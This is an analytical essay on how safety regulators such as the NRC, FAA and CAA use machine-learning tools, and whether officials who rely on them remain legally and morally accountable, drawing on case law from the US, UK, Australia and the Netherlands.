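# Keeping Human Decisions Accountable When a Safety Regulator Relies on Machine Learning

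## What safety regulators do and where they use machine learning

A safety regulator is a public body that licenses and inspects hazardous activities or products and penalizes those who break the rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this for reactors and radioactive materials, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for flying, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and medical devices. Britain has the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and, for most workplaces, the Health and Safety Executive. Because officials can stop a reactor from starting or ground an aircraft type, the law generally expects a named official or board to make each such decision and to give reasons that others can challenge.

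Many of these officials now use machine-learning software to choose which sites to visit, sort incident reports, search licence applications and write first drafts. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a federal body that studies how US agencies work, cites a 2020 count of 157 uses of such tools across 64 agencies and a later survey that found more than 1,200, including planned uses. An official who signs a decision has to answer for it, but may be unable to explain how the software that shaped it produced its output, or say whether the output would be the same after the next update.

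### Four tasks, and who signs

Apart from emergency planning, a safety regulator has four tasks (NRC, 2025). It makes regulations, issues licences, carries out inspections and enforces its rules, and different people sign for each task.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commissioners vote on rules after the public has commented. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) usually proposes rules and ministers sign them. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, the NRC received nearly 140 submissions on a rule, finalized in October 2026, that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test data from government demonstration programmes. Some commenters feared that the rule would lower safety standards, so the NRC added a subsection to make clear that the standards have not changed. Anyone can therefore trace the complaint, the NRC's answer and the change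 in wording.

A licence starts with an application, often thousands of pages long, which the regulator's engineers check against the rules. They write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation, and a manager with delegated authority signs most licences and amendments. For a new reactor, the NRC must also hold a hearing, even when nobody contests the application. The agency used to hold this hearing towards the end of its review but will now hold it about 30 days after it dockets (formally accepts) the application, according to *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (Nuclear News, 2026). NRC officials want the hearing to serve public engagement. It will presumably now take place before the staff have done most of their technical work, so more will depend on the written evaluation and on whatever they used to prepare it.

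Inspectors write up what they find on site, and a supervisor usually signs the report. If the findings are serious, a more senior official usually signs the fine or the order to shut down, though an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive can sign a notice on the spot to stop dangerous work. Karanicolas groups detecting, investigating and prosecuting violations together as regulatory enforcement. This grouping is useful because the process that leads to a penalty starts long before anyone signs it, with someone's choice of where to look, which usually nobody has to sign for.

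The accountable decision-maker is the official who has legal authority to decide, must give reasons, and can be challenged and sanctioned. *AI in Regulation*, guidance for regulators from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, places all responsibility on this official and none on the software or its vendor. But a regulator's tool, meaning a machine-learning system that the regulator itself uses, mostly operates in the work before the decision, which no one signs. It affects which sites get visited, which reports are grouped together and which paragraph of an application a reviewer reads first.

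### Machine learning, and how it changes

Karanicolas defines machine-learning systems as algorithms that can improve themselves from training data. Programmers give the software many past examples instead of writing the rule that turns an input into an output. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the examples well enough. For instance, a model fitted to ten years of inspection records can identify which features of a factory tended to go with violations and then score factories that no inspector has visited.

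The Ministry for Regulation calls this predictive AI. Its other category is generative AI, which produces new content. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which is trained on text and produces text. Regulators use these models for search, summary and drafting. A reviewer might ask one where a reactor application deals with the failure of a cooling pump and receive a fluent paragraph with references. The paragraph may be right, but it may also cite a passage that does not exist, because these models produce plausible text whether or not it has a basis in fact. The ministry warns that such an error can go unnoticed without human review.

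Models also differ in whether they change after approval. A locked system's parameters stay fixed between approved releases. If the CAA approved a model for labelling incident reports in January and installed no new release, the model would still use the same parameters in June. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after approval, through continued learning or repeated updates. For example, a monitor on a reactor pump might keep relearning what normal vibration looks like. It would adjust to a new season or operating pattern without help, but it might also come to treat the slow wear of a bearing as normal.

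Locking a model does not keep it accurate. Drift is a change in the data or the world that alters a model's performance although the model has not changed. A report-labelling model from the years before drones were common would have no good label for a drone near a runway, and might file the growing number of such reports under bird strikes. (The New Zealand guidance uses the word differently, for decisions that slide towards automation without anyone choosing it.)

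US federal documents on this subject have recently become harder to search because they now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk, in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that agencies need not revise earlier regulations or contracts, and that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. In the wording reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers exactly the systems that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that outdoes people in every domain, but when the FDA (2026) writes of the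 SI tools its employees use, it means software such as Elsa, its staff assistant. One NRC page uses both terms, crediting an "AI and Data Steering Committee" with preparing the agency for "responsible SI".

### What the tools do

Ranking sites for inspection is the oldest of these uses and the easiest to justify, since no regulator can visit every site. Karanicolas gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which worked with the University of Chicago on a model to choose which facilities to inspect under the federal hazardous-waste law. The agency reports a 47% improvement in detecting violations. If that is a relative gain, inspectors who used to find violations at 30 of every 100 sites would now find them at 44. However, the figure is for a proof of concept and comes from the agency's own inventory of its AI projects. The records behind such a model also cover only places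 that inspectors chose to visit, so the model will rate as safe a type of plant that inspectors neglected for years. The Ministry for Regulation points out that predictive systems tend to repeat and amplify inconsistency and unfairness in past decisions.

The FAA uses machine learning mainly on incident reports, which pilots, controllers and mechanics write as free text, so the same thing appears under many names. In Univision's *La Administración Federal de Aviación usará IA para tu vuelo*, Jodi Baker, a senior safety manager at the agency, said she had spent countless hours on databases that listed one aircraft as "Boeing 737", "B737" and "B-737". Staff used to reconcile such entries by hand. A trained model can merge them quickly, and analysts can then count events across databases. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, because a model that merged the 737 MAX with the older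 737s would hide a distinction an investigator might need. The FAA has also used AI analysis to help decide where to limit mixed helicopter traffic near airports, and to help adjust flight schedules during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Baker said that people validate what the models produce and that the models do not make the decisions. Her account describes the intended practice, for which she is responsible, and does not measure how often the validators catch a mistake.

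Kristy Kiernan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, whom Univision also quotes, pointed out that no dataset records how many times a person stepped in and kept a situation safe, although people often say that human error causes 80% of accidents. A model trained only on incident reports has no data about those interventions.

The NRC has concentrated its effort on searching and summarising applications. In October 2023 its chair asked the staff to review how AI could streamline the agency's work, according to a later NRC staff paper. The result that employees see is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot launched in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), employees type questions on an internal website, and an OpenAI model answers from NRC documents instead of the open web. The agency's technical staff wrote standing context into the tool, including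 the NRC's mission and its principles of good regulation, so that users need not add it to every question. They have also "tweaked" it since launch, according to Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect. Restricting a language model to a known set of documents makes it less likely to invent things, but it can still misstate a document that it has retrieved correctly.

On top of the general chatbot, the NRC has built "companions" for particular jobs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, presents two for power uprates, which are requests to run a licensed reactor at a higher output. One serves the project manager and the other the technical reviewer, and both come with curated documents and predefined prompts so that staff can trace an output to its source. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, staff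 are also piloting its generative tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment facility, and they use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. For 2026, the NRC planned to extend its tools to acceptance reviews, which check that an application is complete enough to examine, and to pilot AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with less prompting.

Outsiders can see little of this. US agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and in 2025 the Justice Department listed 315, the Department of Health and Human Services nearly 450, and the NRC four. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop that the agency had many more but "rolled them up", and that most were still pilots. In its single entry for SimplifAI, the NRC describes the tool's purpose as efficiency and consistency in "licensing, oversight, and other regulatory activities". The description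 is accurate, but a company can learn almost nothing from it about whether the tool was used in reviewing its own application.

Graham (2026) reported Sall's view that the software is shortening reviews, by months according to the headline, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. This may well be true, but it is the agency's own claim and would be hard to check because the NRC has changed so much else. In *Licensing Efficiencies*, the agency also describes drafting safety evaluations earlier and cutting its estimates of review time by at least 15%, so reviews would probably have become shorter even without the software.

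The NRC has promised a new AI strategy, but its page on the subject, updated on 29 October 2026, lists only the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of September 2025. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported from the agency's September 2026 workshop that a "refreshed" strategy, with goals for 2027 and beyond, was still months away. At the workshop, Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said that success would mean inspectors spending less time on administration or reviewers finding information faster, with no loss in the quality or independence of decisions. Time saved is easy to measure, but nobody will notice that a search missed a relevant passage unless they check for it.

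So far, applicants have gone further than regulators in using AI to draft documents. *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, published by FedScoop, describes an experiment in which a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. The department says this took one day, while a team of people usually needs four to six weeks. The NRC was among its partners. If applicants can produce text at that rate, reviewers will want software to read it, and licensing files could routinely include AI summaries of AI-written text.

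### The CAA's strategy and the question of AI regulating AI

The CAA has set out its plans more fully than either American agency. In November 2024 it published a strategy in three documents. In the part on its own use of AI, the CAA (2024) sorts possible tools into five categories: modelling, creating content, analysing data, managing knowledge and making decisions. For example, a tool might do a first evaluation of approval applications, summarising where each complies and where it does not, or search safety data for "weak signals" that might justify an investigation. The CAA would let software support or automate decisions mainly where the risk is low. Staff must not rely solely on an AI tool's output, and one criterion for assessing a new tool is that humans remain responsible for decisions. However, the CAA exempts ordinary consumer tools in routine use from that assessment, and the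 exemption would seem to cover much everyday summarising. The CAA also disclosed that it had used generative AI to help draft the strategy, and that its team had checked the content.

In its overarching document, the CAA (2024) called using AI to regulate AI "an eventual possibility" that it did not expect to explore "at this stage". It has not announced a change since. In June 2026, its website described the CAA as "an AI‑enabled and AI‑enabling regulator", still referred readers to the 2024 documents, and set out two programmes for 2026/27, one to map how the aviation industry uses AI and one to clarify which rules apply. Neither programme involves AI overseeing other AI.

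Even so, the pilots on the same page are bringing the CAA closer to using AI to regulate AI. One, from spring 2026, tests whether AI can sort and label mandatory occurrence reports, the safety reports that the industry must file. Another, with funding from 2025, tries out AI assistants that help staff review the evidence for new drone operations. Some of those drones will presumably run machine-learning software. When an assistant condenses the evidence about such a drone for a human reviewer, AI is already helping to regulate AI in a small way, and the CAA could reach that point without ever having decided to.

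### Why regulators want them

The most obvious reason regulators use machine learning is the volume of material they handle. The CAA says it receives tens of thousands of occurrence reports every month, and people have to read and code them before anyone can look for patterns. The NRC is also losing experienced staff, and hopes that SimplifAI will preserve some of what they know.

The strongest case for such tools is the collision of an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. *FAA to tell Congress it is taking action after fatal collision* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying that there had been 84 near misses in Washington's airspace in three years, "and no one did anything". The FAA had the records, and it had human analysts with the judgement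 and local knowledge that critics of automation rightly value, but it did not act on the hazard in time. A fair assessment of a regulator's tool has to compare it with how the FAA's analysts and officials performed, not with an ideal official who reads everything.

It is less clear how far better software would have helped. A model that groups similar reports might have linked the 84 events if nobody at the FAA had. But Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, complained that the FAA had ignored warnings about serious safety issues. A tool that finds patterns does little for an agency that doesn't act on the warnings it already has. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described a response that addresses both failings. He promised risk "heat maps" to show where hazards gather, as well as a new safety office and an agency-wide process to make sure that staff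 act on near misses quickly.

### Relying on a tool and approving a product that changes

Safety regulators use machine learning in their own work and also assess its use by the organizations they regulate, and the two raise different problems. The NRC's reviewers use SimplifAI to read an application, and they may also have to decide whether a plant can run a monitoring system that contains machine learning. The CAA wrote separate strategies for the two cases. At the NRC's workshop, Carusone also distinguished the agency's own tools from those of its licensees. FedScoop reported her as saying that when a licensee uses AI, the agency needs to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail.

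A regulated product is a system, device or plant that needs the regulator's approval. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and the regulator can refuse approval. Approval applies to the product as it was on the day of the decision, but an adaptive system may behave differently six months later, so officials have to decide in advance which changes the approval will cover.

When the regulator itself uses a tool, there is usually no applicant and no outside approval. The agency chooses the software, decides how much testing is enough and installs the updates, though the model often belongs to a private vendor. The company or worker affected by the decision may never learn that a tool was involved. The problem here is reliance, because the accountable decision-maker signs for a conclusion that rests partly on an output whose origin neither the decision-maker nor the affected party can fully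 inspect. An official who uses a frequently updated assistant to review a frequently updated product faces both problems in the same case.

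## What makes a regulator's decision accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountable" as praise for an open or conscientious official, and an outsider can check whether it is met.

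A stop-work notice from the Health and Safety Executive has all of these parts. British law lets an inspector prohibit an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, risks serious injury. The inspector must put that opinion and the reasons for it in writing. The employer can then appeal to an employment tribunal, which can question the inspector and cancel the notice. In 2013 inspectors served such a notice on Chevron because corrosion seemed to have made the stairways to a North Sea helideck unsafe. Chevron had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal could rely on those test results, although the inspectors did not have them when they served the notice. The tribunal's job was to decide whether the stairways had been dangerous, and it could cancel the notice without finding fault with the inspectors.

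Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition of accountability, because without it an official is only supplying information. The consequences need not be a fine or dismissal, and they can come from someone other than the forum to which the official answers. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failure may still push a minister to act.

Under this definition, publishing information is necessary for accountability but not enough. The NRC lists SimplifAI in a public inventory, but it does not have to defend the entry before anyone in particular. Consultation also differs from accountability because it happens before a decision rather than after. The NRC was consulting when it answered comments on its test-data rule, and it would have to account for the rule if an opponent challenged it in court.

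### Cause, liability, authority and control

Suppose a regulator's tool ranks a chemical plant as low risk, no inspector visits for four years, and then a tank bursts. The causes would include corrosion, poor maintenance and perhaps the ranking. The software still cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, because it has no obligation to justify itself and cannot face consequences. But its role as a possible cause matters to a forum. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality as part of accountability. If the agency kept no record of the plant's score, or of whether anyone acted on it, the forum cannot tell what the agency has to answer for.

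A regulator can be accountable without being liable. Liability means that the law can make someone pay or can punish them. In 1973, a fire that started in the lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 killed most of the people aboard. The airline and victims' families sued the US government, alleging that aviation officials, who only spot-checked manufacturers' work, had certified the aircraft type without inspecting the part where the fire began. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that the government was immune because deciding how to use a limited number of inspectors is a policy judgement for which Congress had not allowed damages. Using a model to rank sites for inspection is a similar way to allocate inspectors, so an American court would probably treat a bad ranking the same way. Congress or an inspector general could still demand an explanation from the regulator.

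Authority is the legal power to decide, and control is the practical ability to determine what happens. A vendor that updates a ranking model can change which plants get inspected, although it has no authority over inspections. The official who signs the inspection plan has that authority but may not know about the update.

### What public law requires of a decision

American and British courts check much the same things when they review an official's decision. The official must have statutory power to make it, must not delegate that power without permission, and must actually exercise any discretion it carries. The official must also consider the factors the statute makes relevant and disregard those it does not. The person affected usually needs reasons for the decision, a record to check them against, and somewhere to complain.

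The leading American case on the reasons an agency must give, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), concerned a safety regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. In 1981 it dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under the State Farm standard, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Its decision fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence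 or is too implausible to reflect expertise.

Courts judge the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. A regulator that relied on a model's output and did not keep it could therefore have difficulty defending its decision. Running the same question on a newer version of the model may produce a different output from the one the official saw.

In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court said that the person who decides must "hear" the evidence, but accepted that assistants could sift and analyse it first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court added that judges should not normally question an official about how he reached his conclusion. In a 2004 telecommunications case, a federal appeals court held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates but not to outside bodies, unless Congress clearly allows it.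 Outside bodies may still supply facts and advice. By analogy, a regulator can probably use a vendor's model to inform a licensing decision but cannot let the model make it.

The British starting point is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an official decided in the minister's name to take over a food company's factory. The Court of Appeal accepted this because no minister could attend to every such matter in person. Under the Carltona principle, the official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for the choice of official if that person was unfit for the work.

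Software probably could not take the official's place. The court assumed that the official was a person whom the minister had chosen and could replace, and Parliament has passed specific legislation when it wanted computers to decide. For instance, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The principle was also made for government departments, whereas the CAA and the Health and Safety Executive are separate statutory bodies that rely mainly on their own statutes for powers to delegate. A stop-work notice requires an inspector's opinion, so a notice that a model generated before any inspector had formed one would lack its legal basis.

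British courts also forbid officials to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance to one answer. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the rule, provided officials would listen to an applicant with something new to say. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the planning minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court ruled against him, finding that he had in effect let his colleague decide. A regulator that automatically refused every application its tool flagged would probably be fettering its discretion and, in effect, letting the tool decide.

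Lawyers expect such challenges. The law firm Jenner, in *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* (2025), suggested that over-reliance on an algorithm could count as fettering the regulator's discretion, and that text invented by a model could make a decision irrational. This is a forecast, and the firm has an interest in it because it would handle the lawsuits. But the government pressure it describes is real. In March 2025 the chancellor told regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, that they would face speed targets and two reviews a year.

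The duty to consider what is relevant includes a duty to gather the relevant information. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its facial-recognition software was free of racial or sexual bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret. The judges found this commercially understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their legal duty on equality. They expected the police to take reasonable steps to check the tool, though not to explain individual matches. A safety regulator that buys a closed model should expect to be held to the same standard.

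Much of this remains untested. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although particular statutes and fairness often require them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), the Law Commission has begun a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The commission acknowledges that the law is unsettled on when a public body may use automation to carry out a statutory function, and that judicial review may be poorly suited to examining the results.

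There is a larger gap in accountability when a regulator takes no enforcement action. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), the FDA had refused a request from prisoners on death row to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Courts would probably also decline to review a complaint from neighbours of a plant that a model had put it at the bottom of the inspection list. The neighbours would have to take the matter to a legislature or the press.

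### Three cases about simpler software

The best-known court cases on automated government decisions are useful even though none involved machine learning. In each one, officials relied on software and someone then asked who had decided what.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, which it called a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later maintained that it had not yet decided whether to waive the interest.

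The Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the tax office's letter was the natural one. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what its official had in mind. He also doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare, because officials and automated systems now depend on each other so much.

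Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the tax office has since said that waiving interest requires both the mental process and its communication.

In this case, the rule that only a human mind can decide protected the agency that had automated its letters and harmed the man who believed one. Under the same rule, a plant could receive an automated acceptance letter from a safety regulator, install a modification, and then learn that it had no approval because nobody had considered the letter. A company that received an automatic shutdown order could also argue that nobody had ordered it to shut down. Kerr's approach is better for accountability because it holds the agency to what it issued and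 leaves it to correct mistakes openly.

The Dutch case concerned permits for six farms near protected peat bogs. Under a national programme, the provincial authority had to use a calculation program called AERIUS to work out how much nitrogen each farm would deposit on the bogs. An environmental group challenged the permits before the Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court. The court saw advantages in partly automated decisions but also a risk that outsiders could not check them. Its ruling, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), held that a programme which looks like a "black box" to objectors puts them at an unfair disadvantage in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it in full, in time and without waiting for a request, so that others could assess and contest them.

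The court applied this test to the government's forecast that average nitrogen deposition would fall from 1,830 to 1,445 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2030. The programme shared out part of this expected fall as room for new permits. Only 75 of the 385 moles came from the programme's own measures, and the rest depended on existing trends continuing. But measured ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The province said the forecast allowed for this, but the court found no document that showed how. The court also found that the government had described its growth assumption of 2.5% a year as a safety buffer without stating what growth it expected, so nobody could work out how large the buffer was.

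The judges did all this without reading the program's code, by comparing what went into the calculation with outside evidence. They also placed the duty to publish on the ministers behind the programme rather than on the province that signed the permits, which makes sense where the signatory knows little about the tool. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had ignored this part of the ruling. It matters well beyond the six farms because people filed 4,299 permit applications in the programme's first eighteen months, and one bad assumption could have affected all of them.

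It is less clear what the ruling would achieve for a machine-learning model. An expert with the right inputs can follow a conventional calculation to its result. Publishing a learned model's training data and design choices would expose many faults, but might not tell a farmer why the model produced a particular number. De Poorter and Goossens argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that thorough review by judges becomes more important as officials lose oversight of automated decisions. Judges can review a decision this closely only if someone gives them the information they need.

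Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic that anyone could follow. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the agency would claim a debt for each fortnight in which she had truthfully reported no income. The agency left people to disprove such debts, often with payslips that were years old.

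The government conceded in court in 2019 that such averaging alone could not establish a debt. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation, and tribunal members had later set individual debts aside. The agency did not change the scheme or appeal against those rulings, though an appeal would have produced a public precedent. In Bovens's terms, there had always been forums that could question and judge the officials, but for years there were no consequences. Better explanations of the software would not have helped, because the arithmetic was never hard to understand and the agency had no legal basis for using it this way.

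### If nobody can explain the tool

Machine learning adds a difficulty that was absent from these cases. Two terms need to stay apart here. An explanation is an account of what led a model to its output, while reasons are the facts, rules and judgements that an official gives to justify a decision. The worry is then roughly the following:

1. An official is accountable for a decision only if he or she can give a forum the reasons for it.
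2. If the decision rests on a tool's output, those reasons must include an explanation of the output.
3. The official cannot give that explanation.
4. Therefore the official is not accountable for the decision.

Step 3 depends on technical methods for explaining models, and researchers dispute how far those methods can be trusted. Neither of the two best-known replies from lawyers and administrators addresses this dispute.

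One objection to step 1 is that officials have always depended on people and models they cannot fully check. The NRC manager who signs a reactor licence cannot personally redo the metallurgy, the earthquake analysis and the cooling calculations. *Carltona* and *Morgan* both accept that other people will do most of the work. Step 1 is therefore false if it is read as a claim about what the signatory must personally know.

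For a decision to be accountable, somebody in the agency, not necessarily the manager, must be able to give the reasons for it. If a hearing board doubts the metallurgy, it can call the metallurgist, who has to commit to an answer that other experts can attack. People do invent tidy reasons afterwards, but a metallurgist who does so risks being exposed and losing their reputation. If the conclusion came from an unexplained score, the manager refers the board's question to the reviewer, who refers it to the data team, and nobody there can answer it. Relying on such a score therefore can't be justified by comparing it to relying on staff.

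In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai write that human administrators are prone to well-documented errors and biases, which have sometimes led to major tragedies. This is relevant to whether people or tools make fewer mistakes, but an agency that makes fewer mistakes could still become harder to question.

The other reply, from Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is that government uses of machine learning "fit well within existing legal frameworks" (*Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, 2017). In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the longer article behind that essay, they acknowledge that American law on delegation has always assumed a human recipient of power. But they point out that people still choose the data, the algorithm's goal and how officials use its output. They expect the human choice of goal to be pivotal when courts assess particular uses.

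If they are right, step 2 is false. An official can justify relying on a tool by showing what it predicts, what data it learned from and how accurate it was in tests. Similarly, an inspector relies on a pressure gauge because of its calibration record, without knowing its electronics. This seems compatible with *State Farm*, since tested accuracy can provide a rational connection between facts and choice. Judges also defer to agencies on technical forecasts. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told lower courts to be at their most deferential when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

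Step 2 is too strong, because it would rule out the gauge. But Coglianese and Lehr's reply works much better for some tasks than for others. It works well for ranking sites for inspection, because an agency can visit some sites at random, compare the results with the model's predictions and show the comparison to anyone who doubts the model. A high score also doesn't establish that a company has done anything wrong. An inspector has to visit the site and find a problem first.

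Machine learning is less suited to licensing. Coglianese and Lehr observe that an applicant today qualifies by meeting the criteria in a rule, whereas machine learning would allow an agency to decide based on a risk forecast that draws on hundreds of variables. Under the current approach, applicants can ask which criterion they failed and dispute it. If an applicant learns only that a generally accurate model rates her plant as risky, she has little to dispute, because the model's average accuracy does not show whether her plant is an exception. The rule against fettering exists to let her argue that her plant is an exception. The agency would need findings about her plant that support its decision without the model's score, and more testing of the model would not supply them.

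Frequent updates cause a further problem, because the test results apply to the old version. Coglianese and Lehr partly concede this when they write that a hypothetical regulation whose content comes from a continuously running and updating algorithm "might be legally problematic given the need for reason-giving and transparency."

Their article also predates modern language models. In 2017 they expected software to fill in factual passages of an official document and people to explain its background and purposes. A large language model can now draft that explanation too. This makes step 2 less of a threat, because a reviewer who checks a drafted paragraph against the application and agrees with it can adopt it as her own reasons, regardless of how the model produced it. If she signs without checking, the document contains reasons that nobody at the agency held, and explaining the model would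 not change that.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim about machine learning, but it holds where a score replaces a finding about a particular case and the agency can defend itself only by citing average performance. Coglianese (2021) goes further than his earlier defence with Lehr. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that responsible automation might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the present system does, partly because algorithms could be more faithful agents of democratic institutions. That may prove true of a well-run agency, but Robodebt's software faithfully carried out unlawful instructions.

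### Blame without control

Some philosophers think that learning machines leave no one to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. He argued that the maker or operator of a machine that keeps learning cannot, in principle, predict what it will do. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

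His argument is stronger for adaptive systems than for locked ones, which an agency can at least test in the form it will use. Even where the argument holds and no one can be blamed for an output, officials can still be accountable. They took on the job of answering for the agency's decisions, and someone at the agency chose the tool, decided how much testing was enough and set the reviewers' workload. All of this was foreseeable and under human control, so a forum can ask about it even if no one could have predicted the output that did the harm.

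In practice, the greater danger may be that the wrong person is blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators saw a light that seemed to show a valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. Much of the early blame went to the operators.

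A licensing reviewer could end up in the same position if managers shorten her deadline, give her an assistant that summarises the application, and require her to sign the evaluation. If the summary omits a known weakness in a pump and she doesn't catch it, she will have signed a flawed evaluation. How often people in her place catch such omissions can be tested in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its failure to flag a problem, despite other evidence. New Zealand's guidance places all responsibility on the official, which correctly stops anyone from blaming the machine. But it could also produce a crumple zone if the official who signs has no say over the tool. Under Bovens's definition, the accountable actor can be an organization as well as a person. An inquiry into the missed weakness should therefore question the managers who bought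 the assistant and set the deadline, as well as the reviewer.

### Whether automated-decision laws protect companies

The best-known law on automated decisions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would not help most licence holders, because it protects natural persons (human beings) and most licence holders are organisations. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. Jak (2018), in *Een black box voor een black box?*, notes the limit to natural persons, reads Article 22 as a prohibition and asks what it means for government decisions.

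Airlines, drug manufacturers and reactor operators are nearly always companies. If a European regulator let software revoke an airline's operating certificate, the airline could not rely on Article 22. A pilot who lost her licence in the same way could, and so could a farmer who trades in his own name. The protection therefore depends on whether the licence holder is an individual or a company, regardless of how dangerous the activity is.

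Britain loosened its version in 2025, when the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally permit significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided the organization tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for a pilot's medical certificate. The new articles still protect only individuals, so HSF Kramer was right about organizations but a little too sweeping about private citizens when it wrote at the end of 2025 that no specific legal framework governs the state's automated decisions about either.

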